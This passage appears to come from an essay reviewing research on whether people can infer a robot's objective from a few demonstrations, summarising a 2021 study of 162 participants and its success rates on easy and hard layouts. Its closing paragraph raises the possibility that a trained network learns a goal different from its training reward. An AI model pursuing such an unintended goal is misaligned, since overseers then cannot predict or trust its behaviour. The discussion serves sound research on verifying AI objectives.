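A person could infer the machine's objective by watching a few well-chosen examples of its behaviour, as Brown and Niekum suggested, instead of setting questions. Huang and colleagues had already proposed a version of this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (2017), which treats people as approximate Bayesian learners who choose from a list of candidate rewards. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the true reward has to be on that list. This is a serious limit for safety, because the objectives people most need to discover may be ones they haven't thought of.

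The 2021 paper tested how well people learn from such demonstrations. In one of its three games, a robot earns 26 points for delivering a package and loses 1 for every action and 3 for entering mud. If the robot takes two extra actions to avoid mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is more than 2 points. The viewer still can't predict that the robot will go through the mud when the detour takes four extra actions, because that requires knowing that the penalty is below 4.

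In two studies, 162 people watched demonstrations and then had to give the robot's best route in new layouts. The researchers rated a layout as hard if only a narrow range of rewards would lead to the best route. Participants found the best route in 89% of easy layouts, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

In the first study, people who saw the set-cover algorithm's demonstrations gave the best route 61% of the time, compared with 65% for moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the least informative ones. These differences were not statistically significant, but participants also tended to rate demonstrations as less informative the more information they contained in theory. They saw only two or three demonstrations per game, so they may have had too little time to digest them. Unlike an ideal learner, people evidently don't extract every inequality from a single route.

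In the second study, everyone saw five demonstrations per game. Putting easy ones first worked no better overall than putting them last. On hard layouts, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations did better than those who worked up from easy ones, by 46% to 34%. Removing clutter and changing one thing at a time between demonstrations also helped, raising the success rate on hard layouts from 31% to 45%. Some participants' comments suggested that they were memorising routes instead of working out what the robot valued, which wouldn't help them predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar place.

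The results on hard layouts matter most for checking an objective, because those layouts distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour everywhere else. Participants averaged below 50% on them in every condition, although they already knew which features mattered and only had to work out the weights. People can learn to predict a simple robot's ordinary behaviour from a few examples, but they are still poor at predicting what it will do when its options are nearly equal.

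The algorithm also needs the machine's reward function as input. This is available for a robot that plans with an explicit list of weights, and its owner may learn more from a few demonstrations than from the list. Nobody has such a list for a large network trained on rewards. If a developer used the training reward instead, the demonstrations would show the goal the network was meant to learn, which may differ from the one it learned.
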